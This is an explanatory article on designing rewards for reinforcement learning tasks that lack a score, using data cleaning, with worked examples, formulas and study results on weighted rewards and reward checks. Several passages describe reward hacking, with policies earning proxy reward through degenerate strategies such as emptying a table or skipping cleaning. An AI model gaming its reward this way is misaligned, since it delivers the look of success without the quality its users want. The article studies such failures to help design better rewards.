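# Rewards for tasks without a score: hand-written weights and reward models learned from human labels

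## What a reward is and what is missing when a task has no score

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward on later attempts. In chess and video games, the reward can be based on the result or the score. Cleaning a customer database, driving a passenger across town and answering a question well have no built-in score. For tasks like these, someone has to supply the reward, either as a hand-written formula or as a second model that predicts what people would think of the result.

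The approach rests on a conjecture called the reward hypothesis. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in their university lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, give Richard Sutton and Michael Littman's version, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single received number. If the hypothesis is right, a suitable number exists for data cleaning too, but someone still has to find it.

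### One cleaning episode

Suppose a table of six customer records has an age column. Five cells read 30, 32, 34, 34 and 310, and the sixth is empty. The two 34s are the same customer entered twice, and 310 is a typo for 31. Three operations are available: fill the empty cell with the column's mean, delete any row with an age over 120, and delete repeated rows.

Each operation is an action. The policy is the rule that looks at the current state of the table and picks the next action. Suppose the reward is one point for every defect that an action removes. The return is the sum of the rewards over one whole attempt, or episode. Here are two episodes that use the same three actions in different orders:

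| Order | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill, outliers, duplicates | 30, 32, 34, 34, 310, 88 | 30, 32, 34, 34, 88 | 30, 32, 34, 88 | 3 |
| Duplicates, outliers, fill | 30, 32, 34, 310, empty | 30, 32, 34, empty | 30, 32, 34, 32 | 3 |

Both episodes end with four rows, no gaps and no duplicates, so both earn three points. But filling the gaps first gave one customer an age of 88, which comes only from a typing error in somebody else's entry, and the reward doesn't measure that mistake.

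No fixed order avoids this problem. *AegisTS* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to time-series cleaning, fills missing values first, on the grounds that outlier detection is error-prone while gaps remain. In the toy table that is the worse order, though filling with the median (34) would have made it harmless. Berti-Equille (2026) points out in *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* that each operation changes the data the next one works on, so the best sequence depends on the errors in the particular table.

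Berti-Equille's own system shows what the pieces look like at working size. Nine numbers describe the state of the table, among them the share of missing cells, the share of rows still present and how far the columns have drifted from their starting distributions. The actions fill gaps, treat outliers or rescale columns. An episode lasts six steps, and later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones:

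$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^5 r_6, \qquad \gamma = 0.99$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $G$ is the return. A policy $\pi$ can produce different outcomes on different runs, so training aims to maximise the expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G]$. Policies can then be ranked by $J$. If the reward is wrong, the ranking is wrong, and better training only picks the wrong policy more reliably. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a perfect optimisation algorithm is "only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing".

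### Tasks with and without a score

Research on reinforcement learning mostly takes the reward as given. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that research environments usually come with a reward, while real applications often have none or have one that is hard to specify. In the field's standard textbook, Knox and colleagues counted four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no performance metric is known.

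Some tasks other than games also have a score. Yu and colleagues describe a popular test environment in which a simulated robot learns to walk. Its reward is a hand-written formula that gives credit for staying up and moving forward and subtracts a penalty for effort. This formula is acceptable as a score because it defines the task. A task has no score when the people who set it would not accept any number the environment produces as a measure of success. Such a task may still have plenty of numbers available, as data cleaning does, with dozens.

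### Why data quality has no score

Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, defined data quality as fitness for use by the people who consume the data, and then asked those people what mattered to them. A first survey of 137 respondents produced 179 attributes. In a second, 355 business-school alumni rated 118 attributes for importance. Accuracy came top, but 99 of the 118 had an average rating in the important half of the scale. Further sorting left fifteen dimensions in four categories, two of which concern the user's situation and the way the data are presented rather than the values themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from this that a dataset is good or bad only relative to a use. The same table can be excellent for calculating a quarterly total and useless for posting letters. This conclusion goes a little further than the survey, which kept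 one category for quality that data have in their own right, but it is the right warning for anyone who has to write a reward.

Later researchers have proposed more than 200 dimensions, by the count in Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*. Five criteria are enough to show the difficulty:

| Criterion | What it asks | What a program needs to compute it |
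|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Are the expected values there? | Usually the table alone |
| Accuracy | Do the values match the facts? | Clean reference data, or an expert |
| Consistency | Is the table free of contradictions? | Sometimes the table alone, sometimes rules learned from clean data |
| Retained rows | How much of the original is left? | The original table |
| Usefulness | Does the table serve its later purpose? | The purpose, and a trial run |

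These goals conflict. Deleting every row with a gap makes the remaining data complete but loses records, while filling the gaps keeps the records but replaces blanks with guesses. Someone training a prediction model may welcome the guesses because training requires rows, but an auditor would rather have the blanks. So there is no neutral way to decide how many lost rows a point of completeness is worth.

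A program can also measure some criteria better than others. Jung and colleagues deliberately corrupted a hospital table, one type of error at a time, and measured how their metrics changed when half the cells in the affected columns were wrong. When they replaced values with others from the same column, a metric for syntactic accuracy moved by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, because every wrong value was legitimate elsewhere in the column. A metric that uses a language model to judge each value in context fell by 0.567. It detected these errors, but it would need about two weeks on a table of 41 million taxi trips, while the other metrics take under two minutes. One consistency metric even rose by 0.376 when typos were added, because it counts unique values and typos create more of them.

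The metrics are still useful. On a second dataset of synthetic patient records, most of the metrics that responded to the errors changed in line with the performance of a model predicting which patients would fall. But those errors were artificial, and the metrics that needed reference values had learned them from data without the injected errors. Jung and colleagues list combining the scores into one number as an open challenge. A weighted average is easy to compute but quickly becomes hard to interpret.

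Ordinary data cleaning has no clean reference either. An extreme reading from a radiation monitor may come from a broken sensor or from the event the sensor was there to detect, and often the table alone is not enough to tell which. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) compared seven automatic cleaning set-ups on financial, clinical and radiation data. Fadlallah could grade the set-ups on about thirty planted errors per dataset. On the original data, Fadlallah could only describe what each set-up did, because nobody knew which suspicious values were wrong.

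Even the graded half produced no overall winner. A plain rule-based checker was best at finding errors, with an F1 score (a combined measure of errors found and false alarms) of 0.561, against 0.421 for the best set-up with a language model. But none of the checker's proposed repairs contained the right value, and some altered data that needed no repair. The most cautious set-up did no damage and repaired nothing. The language model, gpt-oss-20b, was small, so the scores don't show what a stronger model could do. Even with a stronger model, the ranking problem would remain, because which of these two cleaners is better depends on how bad the user considers a wrong correction compared with an uncorrected error.

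### When reinforcement learning is needed at all

Supervised learning requires the correct answer for each training example. With enough pairs of dirty and clean tables, a model could learn the corrections directly, and nobody would have to design a reward. Reinforcement learning is harder to use, but worthwhile when those answers are missing and a person or program can still judge a result. It also suits tasks in which early choices change what later choices can achieve, as in the toy table. Writing a reply to a question usually fits the first case, because there is no single correct text to copy but readers can often tell a better reply from a worse one. A system that copies human examples is also limited by their quality and number, as Yu and colleagues point out.

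Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary for a small cleaning problem. Berti-Equille's basic set of operations allows 112 valid sequences of up to three steps, and a computer can try them all. The advantage of a trained policy is that it can carry over to the next table, whereas a search has to start again. Both approaches need a way to judge which of the 112 results is best, so replacing reinforcement learning with a search does not remove the need for a reward.

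### True quality and its stand-ins

True quality is what the people who set the task want. A proxy reward is any number, written by hand or learned, that is used in place of it. One point per removed defect is a proxy, and so is a model's prediction of what a human inspector would say.

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not improve true quality. If the toy example had a fourth operation that could delete any row, a policy could earn all three points by emptying the table. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention game-playing systems that quit early to avoid negative rewards. The problem also arises in actual data cleaning, where three of the seven rewards that Berti-Equille compared were highest for degenerate strategies.

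Optimisation pressure is how strongly the process pushes towards high proxy reward, whether by training for longer or by picking the top scorer from more candidates. A proxy is usually chosen because it correlates with true quality in ordinary cases. For example, among tables that people have cleaned sensibly, fewer gaps probably does mean better data. But the proxy doesn't restrict a strong optimiser to such tables, and the correlation may not hold elsewhere. Knox and colleagues, following earlier work on AI safety, warn that rewarding behaviour which merely correlates with good performance can therefore lower performance.

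### Three ways to get a reward

The most direct way is to write one. A designer picks measurable criteria $c_1, \dots, c_k$, picks a weight for each, and adds them up:

$$R = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k$$

Anyone can read such a formula and dispute it. The weights are hard to choose because they are exchange rates, such as how much completeness one lost row is worth, and few people know these offhand.

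Another option is to learn the whole reward. People label results as good or bad, rate them, or choose the better of two. A reward model then learns to predict these labels, and its output serves as $R$. Nobody has to name the criteria, so the model can learn qualities that the labellers recognise but can't define. It can also learn accidental patterns in the examples, and these mistakes are harder to find because there is no short formula to inspect.

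A compromise between these is to keep the named criteria $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and use the labels only to fit the weights. We then have only a few numbers to learn and can still inspect the formula. But if the invented age of 88 doesn't affect the value of any criterion, it won't affect the reward either, whatever the weights.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published three early algorithms for learning a reward in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The algorithms reverse the usual problem by starting with optimal behaviour and finding a reward that it maximises. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied this approach to tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify how to trade off different wishes. They assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of known features, so their method is an early example of learning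 the weights for named criteria. Inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous because many rewards explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. It also needs good demonstrations, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that it struggles to do better than the demonstrator.

Other researchers asked people for judgements instead of demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work from 2001 and 2009 in which people gave the rewards themselves. In 2011, two groups independently proposed inferring the objective from qualitative feedback, such as which of two behaviours a person prefers. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues combined such comparisons with deep neural networks, and language model developers later adopted the approach under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

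## Writing a weighted reward for data quality

Writing a weighted reward takes four steps: choose the criteria, put them on a common scale, choose the weights, and add penalties for things to avoid. One of the formulas that Berti-Equille published shows what comes out at the end:

$$R = 0.50\,A + 0.30\,K + 0.20\,Q - 0.10\,D$$

$A$ is the accuracy of a prediction model trained on the cleaned table. $K$ is the share of the original rows that remain. $Q$ is a quality score equal to the share of non-empty cells times the share of non-duplicate rows. $D$ is how far the columns have drifted from their original values. Choosing each number in the formula requires a decision about what the table is for.

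### Criteria and a common scale

A criterion is only usable if a program can compute it for every table the policy produces, so the designer starts from what is measurable and then checks what is missing. This formula does not measure whether the values are true. A made-up value, like the toy customer's age of 88, lowers $A$ only if it makes a prediction worse, and it does not lower $K$ or $Q$.

$A$, $K$ and $Q$ are all shares between 0 and 1, so they can be added directly. Drift has to be rescaled first, because a column of salaries can shift by thousands and a column of heights by a few centimetres. Berti-Equille measures each column's shift with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance the values would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. Dividing by the column's standard deviation makes salaries and heights comparable, and a cap at five standard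 deviations keeps one column with an extreme shift from dominating the others.

The shape of a scale also affects the reward, and the weights don't show it. If a table keeps 80% of its rows, the formula above counts this as 0.80. Another of Berti-Equille's formulas takes the square root and counts it as 0.89, which penalizes moderate deletion less. A third squares it and counts it as 0.64. The squared version is meant for a prediction model that uses the table's rows as worked examples each time it predicts. The model's uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of rows, and Berti-Equille wanted to penalize deletion heavily.

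### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose a table has many incomplete rows, and there are two ways to deal with them:

| | Prediction accuracy | Rows kept | Quality | Drift | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the incomplete rows | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Fill in the gaps | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.88 |

Filling scores higher than deletion, although its predictions are worse, because of how the formula weighs rows against accuracy. Losing a tenth of the rows lowers the score by 0.03, as does losing six percentage points of accuracy. Deletion loses four tenths of the rows here, and no gain in accuracy could make up for that, because even with perfect predictions it would score 0.87.

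Now keep the quality and drift weights fixed and let the accuracy weight $a$ vary, with $0.80 - a$ left over for the rows. The rewards become

$$R_{\text{delete}} = 0.67 + 0.3a, \qquad R_{\text{fill}} = 0.98 - 0.2a$$

The two are equal at $a = 0.62$, and above that deletion scores higher. A designer can ask users how many points of accuracy they would give up to avoid losing a tenth of the rows, instead of asking whether accuracy deserves a weight of 0.50 or 0.65. The published weights correspond to giving up six points, and the weights at the tipping point to about three. For someone who would give up only two, deleting rows is the better choice. In practice designers mostly settle weights by trial and error, though they can also fit them to people's choices.

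An exchange rate depends on the units, so rescaling a criterion changes its effective weight. Suppose accuracy on this task always falls between 0.70 and 0.95, and a colleague stretches that range to run from 0 to 1. The two accuracies become 0.8 and 0.4, and deletion now scores 0.77 and filling 0.68. Their order has reversed, although the four written weights are the same. On the original scale, the accuracy weight has risen from 0.50 to 2.00.

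A criterion's influence also depends on how much its score varies. $Q$ is 1 for both tables, so its weight of 0.20 has no effect on this choice. *MO-GRPO* (2025) addresses the same effect in GRPO, a training method for language models that draws a group of outputs and compares each one's reward with the group's average. When several rewards are summed, those that vary most across the group dominate the comparison, and a reward that varies little can have almost no effect on training. The paper rescales each reward separately before adding them up. This gives every reward a steady influence, but it is also a choice of weights. If outputs barely differ on one criterion because they are all good enough, rescaling turns trivial differences into large ones.

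### Adding penalties

A penalty is a criterion subtracted from the reward, and a policy can often avoid it completely by doing nothing. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies to move a simulated human arm. Their reward combined a bonus for completing the task with penalties for distance from the target and for muscular effort. In a task where the arm had to press the right button out of four, success didn't depend on the exact values of most of the weights. Without the effort penalty, any bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 led to success in every trial, although large bonuses slowed learning. But when the effort penalty's weight was above 10, policies trained on three of the four effort formulas failed the task or could press only the nearest button, and some arms never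 moved.

The effect of a term's weight also depends on how many times the term is added to the total reward. When the arm had to follow a moving target, it received the bonus at every moment it was on target, and a weight of 8, which had worked well for the buttons, was worse than a weight of 1 or less. Berti-Equille's data-cleaning system also gives the full reward after each new operation, so a gap filled by the first operation is counted again in every later reward.

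Some outcomes are better ruled out entirely than penalized in the reward. On tables of 155 and 270 rows, Berti-Equille found that aggressive outlier removal could delete every row, which left the accuracy undefined and broke the training. Part of the fix was a rule that stops the removal if fewer than ten rows would remain.

### Results that no weights can select

Suppose three cleaned tables score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two criteria. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, their rewards are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so one of the lopsided tables always comes first. Many users would want the balanced table, but no choice of weights ranks it first.

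This happens whenever the balanced results fall below the straight line between the extremes. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a tutorial, explains that if the whole curve of best available trade-offs sags inwards, a weighted sum reaches only the two ends of the curve. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested this on a version of Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine must choose between shorter travel times and more valuable treasure. A learning algorithm run with eleven different settings of the weights failed to cover the sagging part of the curve.

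If a company cleans thousands of similar tables and cares only about the average, the weighted sum is right to reject the balanced table. A policy that chooses between the two lopsided tables with equal probability scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, which is better than the balanced table's (0.4, 0.4) on both criteria. But someone with a single customer database would get only one of the lopsided tables, so the better average doesn't help them.

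One alternative is to set a minimum score for each criterion. If a table must score at least 0.3 on both, only the balanced table qualifies. The drawback is that a table scoring 0.29 on one criterion earns nothing, while 0.30 is enough to pass. Early in training, every attempt may fail the threshold, and the reward then doesn't distinguish near misses from worse failures.

Another option is to multiply the criteria. The lopsided tables then score 0 and the balanced one scores 0.16. Doubling the scale of one criterion doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged, so the choice of units no longer matters. The choice of zero point matters a great deal, though, because a criterion at zero makes the whole score zero, and raising a criterion from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the score, just as raising it from 0.5 to 1 does.

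Both alternatives also fit badly with reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards step by step. A weighted sum comes out the same whether the weights are applied at each step or to the totals, but a product can differ. Two steps that earn (1, 0) and (0, 1) have products of 0 and 0, but the product of their totals is 1. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) works through a small problem with a threshold on one objective and travel time as the other. The algorithm settled on a dominated policy, meaning that another available policy was at least as good on both objectives and better on one. A designer can avoid the problem of adding step rewards by computing the product or threshold once, on the finished table, but then the policy learns nothing from the steps in between.

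*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar trouble with nonlinear formulas. A formula equivalent to a product can in theory reach the balanced results, but the paper lists its experiments with such formulas under "empirical failure modes". In one case, the training signal became too noisy for the algorithm to control.

A third option, Chebyshev scalarisation, judges each result by its largest shortfall from an ideal point on any objective. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) lists it as a standard way to reach the results that weighted sums miss. With (1, 1) as the ideal, the balanced table ranks first because its largest shortfall is 0.6, while each lopsided table has one of 1. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes that the ideal point isn't readily available in reinforcement learning, and uses a moving estimate instead.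 A smoothed version of the method was the most robust in its tests on strongly sagging curves. In the Deep-Sea Treasure experiment, the plain version found a more varied set of solutions than the weighted sum but lost some of them as learning went on.

A weighted sum with one or two hard minimums is probably the sensible choice for a first cleaning reward. It is easy to read, and the minimums rule out lopsided results that a user would immediately reject.

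### Seven rewards on the same tables

Berti-Equille has worked on rewards for data cleaning since Learn2Clean, a 2019 system that learned to order six fixed cleaning operations. The 2026 study of its successor is the most direct test of how much the formula matters. The formulas are below, in the notation used above:

| Reward | Formula | What scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Share of filled cells × √K | Any method of filling the gaps |
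| R2 | A | Depended on the dataset |
| R3 | 0.50A + 0.30K + 0.20Q − 0.10D | Filling from similar rows, on nine of ten datasets |
| R4 | 0.70A + 0.20K + 0.10Q − 0.50D | No cleaning, on seven of ten datasets |
| R5 | 5 × the change in R3 at each step | Scores too small to be informative |
| R6 | 1 − a weighted sum of five measures of change | No cleaning |
| R7 | 0.50A′ + 0.35K² + 0.15Q − 0.05D | Tested separately |

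The five measures in R6 are drift (weight 0.30) and the changes in the columns' histograms (0.25), pairwise correlations (0.20), variance (0.15) and skewness (0.10). A second version of R6 adds prediction accuracy. In R2 to R5, $A$ comes from a random forest, a conventional model that combines many decision trees. In R7, $A′$ comes from TabPFN v2, a pre-trained model that makes predictions for a new table without further training.

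The test used ten public classification datasets, ranging from 155 to 48,842 rows. If a dataset had no missing values, Berti-Equille deleted 15% of its values at random. A program then tried all 112 sequences of operations, found the one that scored highest under each reward, and measured how well TabPFN v2 predicted from the resulting table. No policy was trained at this stage, so a bad result could only be due to the reward.

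R1 and both versions of R6 collapsed. R1 gave a perfect 1.000 on all ten datasets, because filling every gap keeps all the rows and leaves no empty cells, however poor the filled-in values are. Predictions from those tables had accuracies ranging from 0.30 to 0.92. R6 came out at about 1.0 because it rewards avoiding changes to the data, and the surest way to do that is to leave them alone. Adding accuracy to the formula didn't help.

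R3 and R4 set different exchange rates between quality, drift and accuracy. If filling 15% of the cells causes a drift of 0.2, R3 adds 0.03 for quality and subtracts 0.02 for drift, so the reward rises even before accuracy is counted. R4 adds 0.015 and subtracts 0.10, so accuracy would have to rise by about twelve points to make up the difference. Although R4 gives accuracy more weight than R3 does, it mostly led to no cleaning at all.

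Berti-Equille concludes that only R2 and R3 discriminate between good and bad sequences. This is a little generous to R3, because its winner was the same kind of operation on nine of the ten datasets. That is close to the study's definition of a trivial reward, one that the same sequence maximises whatever the data. The reported scores are also puzzling, so the list of winning sequences is safer evidence. R2 is the random forest's accuracy, and its best score averaged 0.72. With accuracies no higher than that, R3 could not average more than 0.86, but the reported average is 0.98.

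R7 was the response to these results. To test it, Berti-Equille deleted 15% of the values in all ten datasets, chose sequences on one part of the data and measured predictions on another, and repeated this with eight random splits:

| Strategy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.841 |
| Fill with column means, then rescale | 0.842 |
| Heavier standard cleaning | 0.807 |
| Best sequence according to R3 | 0.843 |
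| Best sequence according to R7 | 0.842 |

The best strategy beat doing nothing by 0.002, which is well within the noise. R3 and R7 selected the same sequence in only 31% of cases, so the choice of reward changed what happened to the data, but it didn't change how useful the data were. Policies trained with the two rewards did no better, and they chose identical sequences in 35 of 40 tests.

Cleaning may matter more for other models, because TabPFN v2 handles missing values itself in every table and so tolerates uncleaned data unusually well. Changing the selection criterion also had more effect than changing the weights. On datasets where one class was rare, Berti-Equille replaced accuracy in the selection with macro-F1, a score that counts rare and common classes equally. This raised macro-F1 by 0.041 over no cleaning, though a separate test suggests that adjusting the model's decision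 threshold is a simpler way to get much of the benefit of this kind of selection.

The drift term turned out to reward staying close to the errors in the dirty table. Berti-Equille originally wanted to bring tables closer to the clean, synthetic data on which TabPFN v2 was trained. Those data weren't available when the reward had to be computed, so the formula measured distance from the dirty table instead. In the toy table, correcting the age of 310 to 31 is the right repair, but the drift term would penalize it heavily.

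To see which distance mattered, Berti-Equille built an approximation of the synthetic data and compared both distances with changes in macro-F1 across thirteen datasets. Distance from the synthetic data still predicted worse results after allowing for drift (a correlation of −0.116), but drift did not reliably predict them once that distance was allowed for. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that drift had been useful only as a proxy for distance from the synthetic data. The available operations also tended to move tables away from the synthetic data, which helps to explain why it was so hard to do better than leaving the tables dirty.

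All of these discoveries depended on the datasets having a column to predict, which let Berti-Equille compare each reward with the accuracy of the predictions. Many real tasks, such as tidying a charity's list of donors, have no such column. If the charity used R1, it would get a perfect score every time.

### Weights in layers

*AegisTS*, the time-series cleaner, has a more elaborate reward and a policy with two levels. The upper one chooses which kind of problem to tackle next, and the lower one chooses a tool for it. Each has its own weighted reward:

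$$R_{\text{low}} = \mu_1\,\text{smoothness} - \mu_2\,\text{change} + \mu_3\,\text{problem reduced} + \mu_4\,\text{task gain}$$

$$R_{\text{high}} = \lambda_1 R_{\text{low}} + \lambda_2\,\text{overall quality gain} - \lambda_3\,\text{computing cost} - \text{penalty}$$

The task gain is the improvement in a small, fast model that does the job the data are meant for, such as forecasting. Once the cleaning is finished, a larger model provides a proper measure of the improvement, which serves as a separate final reward. The study favours weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 for the lower level, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for the upper.

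Nesting one weighted formula inside another makes it harder to see how much each term counts relative to the others. The task gain has a weight of 0.4 inside a term that itself has a weight of 0.4, so its weight at the upper level is only 0.16, before any further rescaling. Removing missing values is rewarded twice, once as a reduction in problems and once as part of the overall quality gain, so calculating its total effect on the reward requires multiplying through both formulas.

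The penalty breaks loops by taking 5.0 points from the policy if it repeats the same choice three times in a row without improvement. Unlike the other terms, the penalty is deliberately not normalised, so no ordinary gain can offset it.

The study varied one weight at a time on two forecasting datasets. Results were fairly stable on the dataset of heavy-equipment readings. On the power-transformer dataset, the error in the repaired values was more sensitive to the weights, particularly the lower-level ones. Too much weight on smoothness left serious errors in place, and too much on limiting computation made the policy stop early. Raising the weight on task gain helped up to 0.4 but then increased the repair error, which the study attributes to artificial patterns that suit the forecasting model.

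Removing whole terms had a larger effect. Without the terms based on counts of missing values, outliers and rule violations, the repair error rose sharply and the downstream gains were limited. Without the task terms, the reward measured only data quality, yet the repair error was not consistently the lowest. The two kinds of terms seem to correct each other.

Relying on a single criterion would be risky, as a comparison of AegisTS with another cleaning tool, Clean4TSDB, shows. On the heavy-equipment data, Clean4TSDB had a lower repair error than AegisTS (0.0058 against 0.0082), but forecasts from its output scored lower (0.836 against 0.987).

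AegisTS needs no clean data to compute its reward, which is an advantage over methods that do. But the evidence for its weights depends on clean data. The researchers added the errors themselves, so they could compare each repair with the original. Someone whose series was already dirty could still check how well it forecasts, but would have no repair error to tune the weights against.

### Six weightings for generated diagrams

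Raising a criterion's weight can make a model's outputs worse on that criterion, as Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) found in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into flow diagrams. The reward combined three scores between 0 and 1: syntax (following the rules of the notation), readability, and fidelity to a reference diagram. An output that wasn't a valid diagram received −1 or, in one variant, 0.

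The table lists the weights and average scores for syntax, readability and fidelity, in that order. The number of valid diagrams out of 105 is in brackets. Both models had first learned from example diagrams.

| Weights and penalty | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1, −1 | 0.888, 0.923, 0.567 (101) | 0.926, 0.934, 0.594 (102) |
| 1:1:1, −1, separate code | 0.876, 0.922, 0.584 (101) | 0.869, 0.923, 0.592 (101) |
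| 1:1:1, 0 | 0.750, 0.964, 0.547 (104) | 0.917, 0.931, 0.594 (99) |
| 3:1:1, −1 | 0.881, 0.930, 0.585 (99) | 0.662, 0.884, 0.551 (82) |
| 1:3:1, −1 | 0.812, 0.946, 0.592 (102) | 0.871, 0.813, 0.593 (82) |
| 1:1:3, −1 | 0.816, 0.962, 0.548 (92) | 0.801, 0.822, 0.564 (38) |

With 60% of the weight on syntax, Llama's syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662. Extra weight on readability or fidelity also lowered the score it was supposed to raise. Qwen was easier to steer, since extra weight on readability did raise its readability score, though its syntax score fell. Extra weight on fidelity still lowered its fidelity score.

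Llama collapsed because training failed to find a policy that the syntax-weighted formula scores much higher. By that formula, diagrams from the collapsed model average 0.68, while those from the model trained with equal weights average 0.86. Rombach and colleagues suggest that this happened because their algorithm learns by comparing four attempts at the same diagram. If the attempts hardly differ in syntax and syntax dominates the reward, the comparison is mostly noise. Weights therefore determine both which result is best and how informative the reward is during training.

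The penalty for invalid diagrams also kept Qwen's output varied. Without it, Qwen began to produce nearly the same simple structure for every description, and its syntax scores clustered around 0.750 with a standard deviation of 0.002. Llama was unaffected. The researchers argue that Llama didn't need the penalty because it already produced valid diagrams reliably after learning from examples. But their own baseline contradicts this, since Llama produced only 36 valid diagrams out of 105 before reinforcement learning, while Qwen produced 78. It remains unclear why the penalty mattered only for Qwen.

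Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the study reports one result per setting and results vary for reasons unrelated to the weights. The top two rows of the table use mathematically identical rewards, yet Llama's syntax scores differ by 0.057. When Llama went straight to reinforcement learning without the example diagrams, the same two rewards gave syntax scores of 0.664 and 0.839, so a collapse like the one with syntax weighting can evidently happen with equal weights too. In that condition, the fidelity-weighted reward beat both of them on syntax and fidelity and came within 0.002 of the better one on readability.

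Even equal weights for the syntax and fidelity scores favor some measurements over others. The syntax score averages sixteen measurements and the fidelity score averages seven, so each fidelity measurement counts more than twice as much as each syntax measurement.

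## Checking a hand-written reward, and how often experts get it wrong

A designer can find many faults in a reward with pencil and paper, before training any policy on it. Knox and colleagues put together eight checks while studying rewards for self-driving cars. Here they are with the faults they would find in a data-cleaning reward:

| Check | Example of a fault in a cleaning reward |
|---|---|
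| Unsafe shaping | It gives points for steps that usually help, such as running the duplicate finder, instead of for the state of the table |
| Wrong ordering | A table that everyone considers worse gets the higher score |
| Wrong risk tolerance | It favours guessing at odds that the users would refuse |
| Loopholes | A trained policy does something undesirable because the reward pays for it |
| Missing criteria | Users care about something that no term measures |
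| Double counting | Two terms measure the same improvement |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer kept changing the formula until the policies trained well |
| Incomplete description | Nobody wrote down the discount factor or when an episode ends |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed. Failing one of the last four is only a warning.

### Comparing two results

People find it hard to score a table out of 100, but they can often say which of two tables is better. So the designer picks two results where everyone agrees which is better and checks that the better one has the higher return. Suppose 5% of the cells in one table are empty, and a second table has zeros in those cells. If the cells hold ages, nearly everyone would prefer the blanks, because a zero could be mistaken for a real age. R1, which rewards filled cells and kept rows and collapsed in Berti-Equille's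 test, gives the table with blanks 0.95 and the table with zeros 1, so this check would have quickly ruled it out.

One wrong pair proves that there is a flaw, but it doesn't measure how bad the reward is overall. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the check into a score. If a person has compared several pairs, and the reward agrees on $P$ of them and disagrees on $Q$, then without ties the score is

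$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. In the paper's example, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A car that succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, though most people would rather leave the car parked. The four options make six pairs, and the reward ranks five of them correctly, for a score of 0.67.

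The researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for a small grid game. With the score, they picked the reward that trained better policies in 93% of cases, compared with 65% without it. A ranking of 12 episodes gave nearly the same scores as a ranking of 1,200, as long as the episodes showed varied behaviour. But the ranking came from the game's performance measure, so it contained no human mistakes. A cleaning project would have to rely on people's judgements.

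### How sure the policy should be

The parked car also illustrates a check on risk. Take a safe result $B$ and a gamble that ends in either a bad result $A$ or a good result $C$. The indifference point is the probability $p$ of the good result at which the gamble and the safe result have the same return:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

For the driving example, this gives $p = 5/6$, so any car that crashed on fewer than one trip in six would be acceptable under this reward.

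In data repair, the safe option is to leave a suspicious cell alone. Suppose this earns 0, a right correction earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. If $p$ is the probability that a correction is right, the two options have equal expected reward when $0 = p - (1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.5$. The best policy therefore changes the cell whenever the new value is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong correction earns −9 instead, the equation becomes $0 = p - 9(1-p)$, and the policy should change the cell only when that probability is above 90%.

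The designer can also work backwards from the certainty users want. If the program should be at least $p$ sure before it overwrites anything, the penalty for a wrong correction should be $p/(1-p)$. A hospital that wants 99% certainty needs a penalty of 99. Choosing a level of certainty is an easier way to weigh a wrong correction against an uncorrected error than choosing a penalty directly. The threshold also depends on the reward for doing nothing. If leaving a known error in place has a reward of −0.5, the threshold for the −9 penalty falls from 90% to 85%.

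### Loopholes, missing criteria and double counting

Designers usually find loopholes in a reward only after training. When a policy does something odd, Knox and colleagues suggest editing the record of the episode just enough to remove that behaviour, then computing the returns of the original and edited versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

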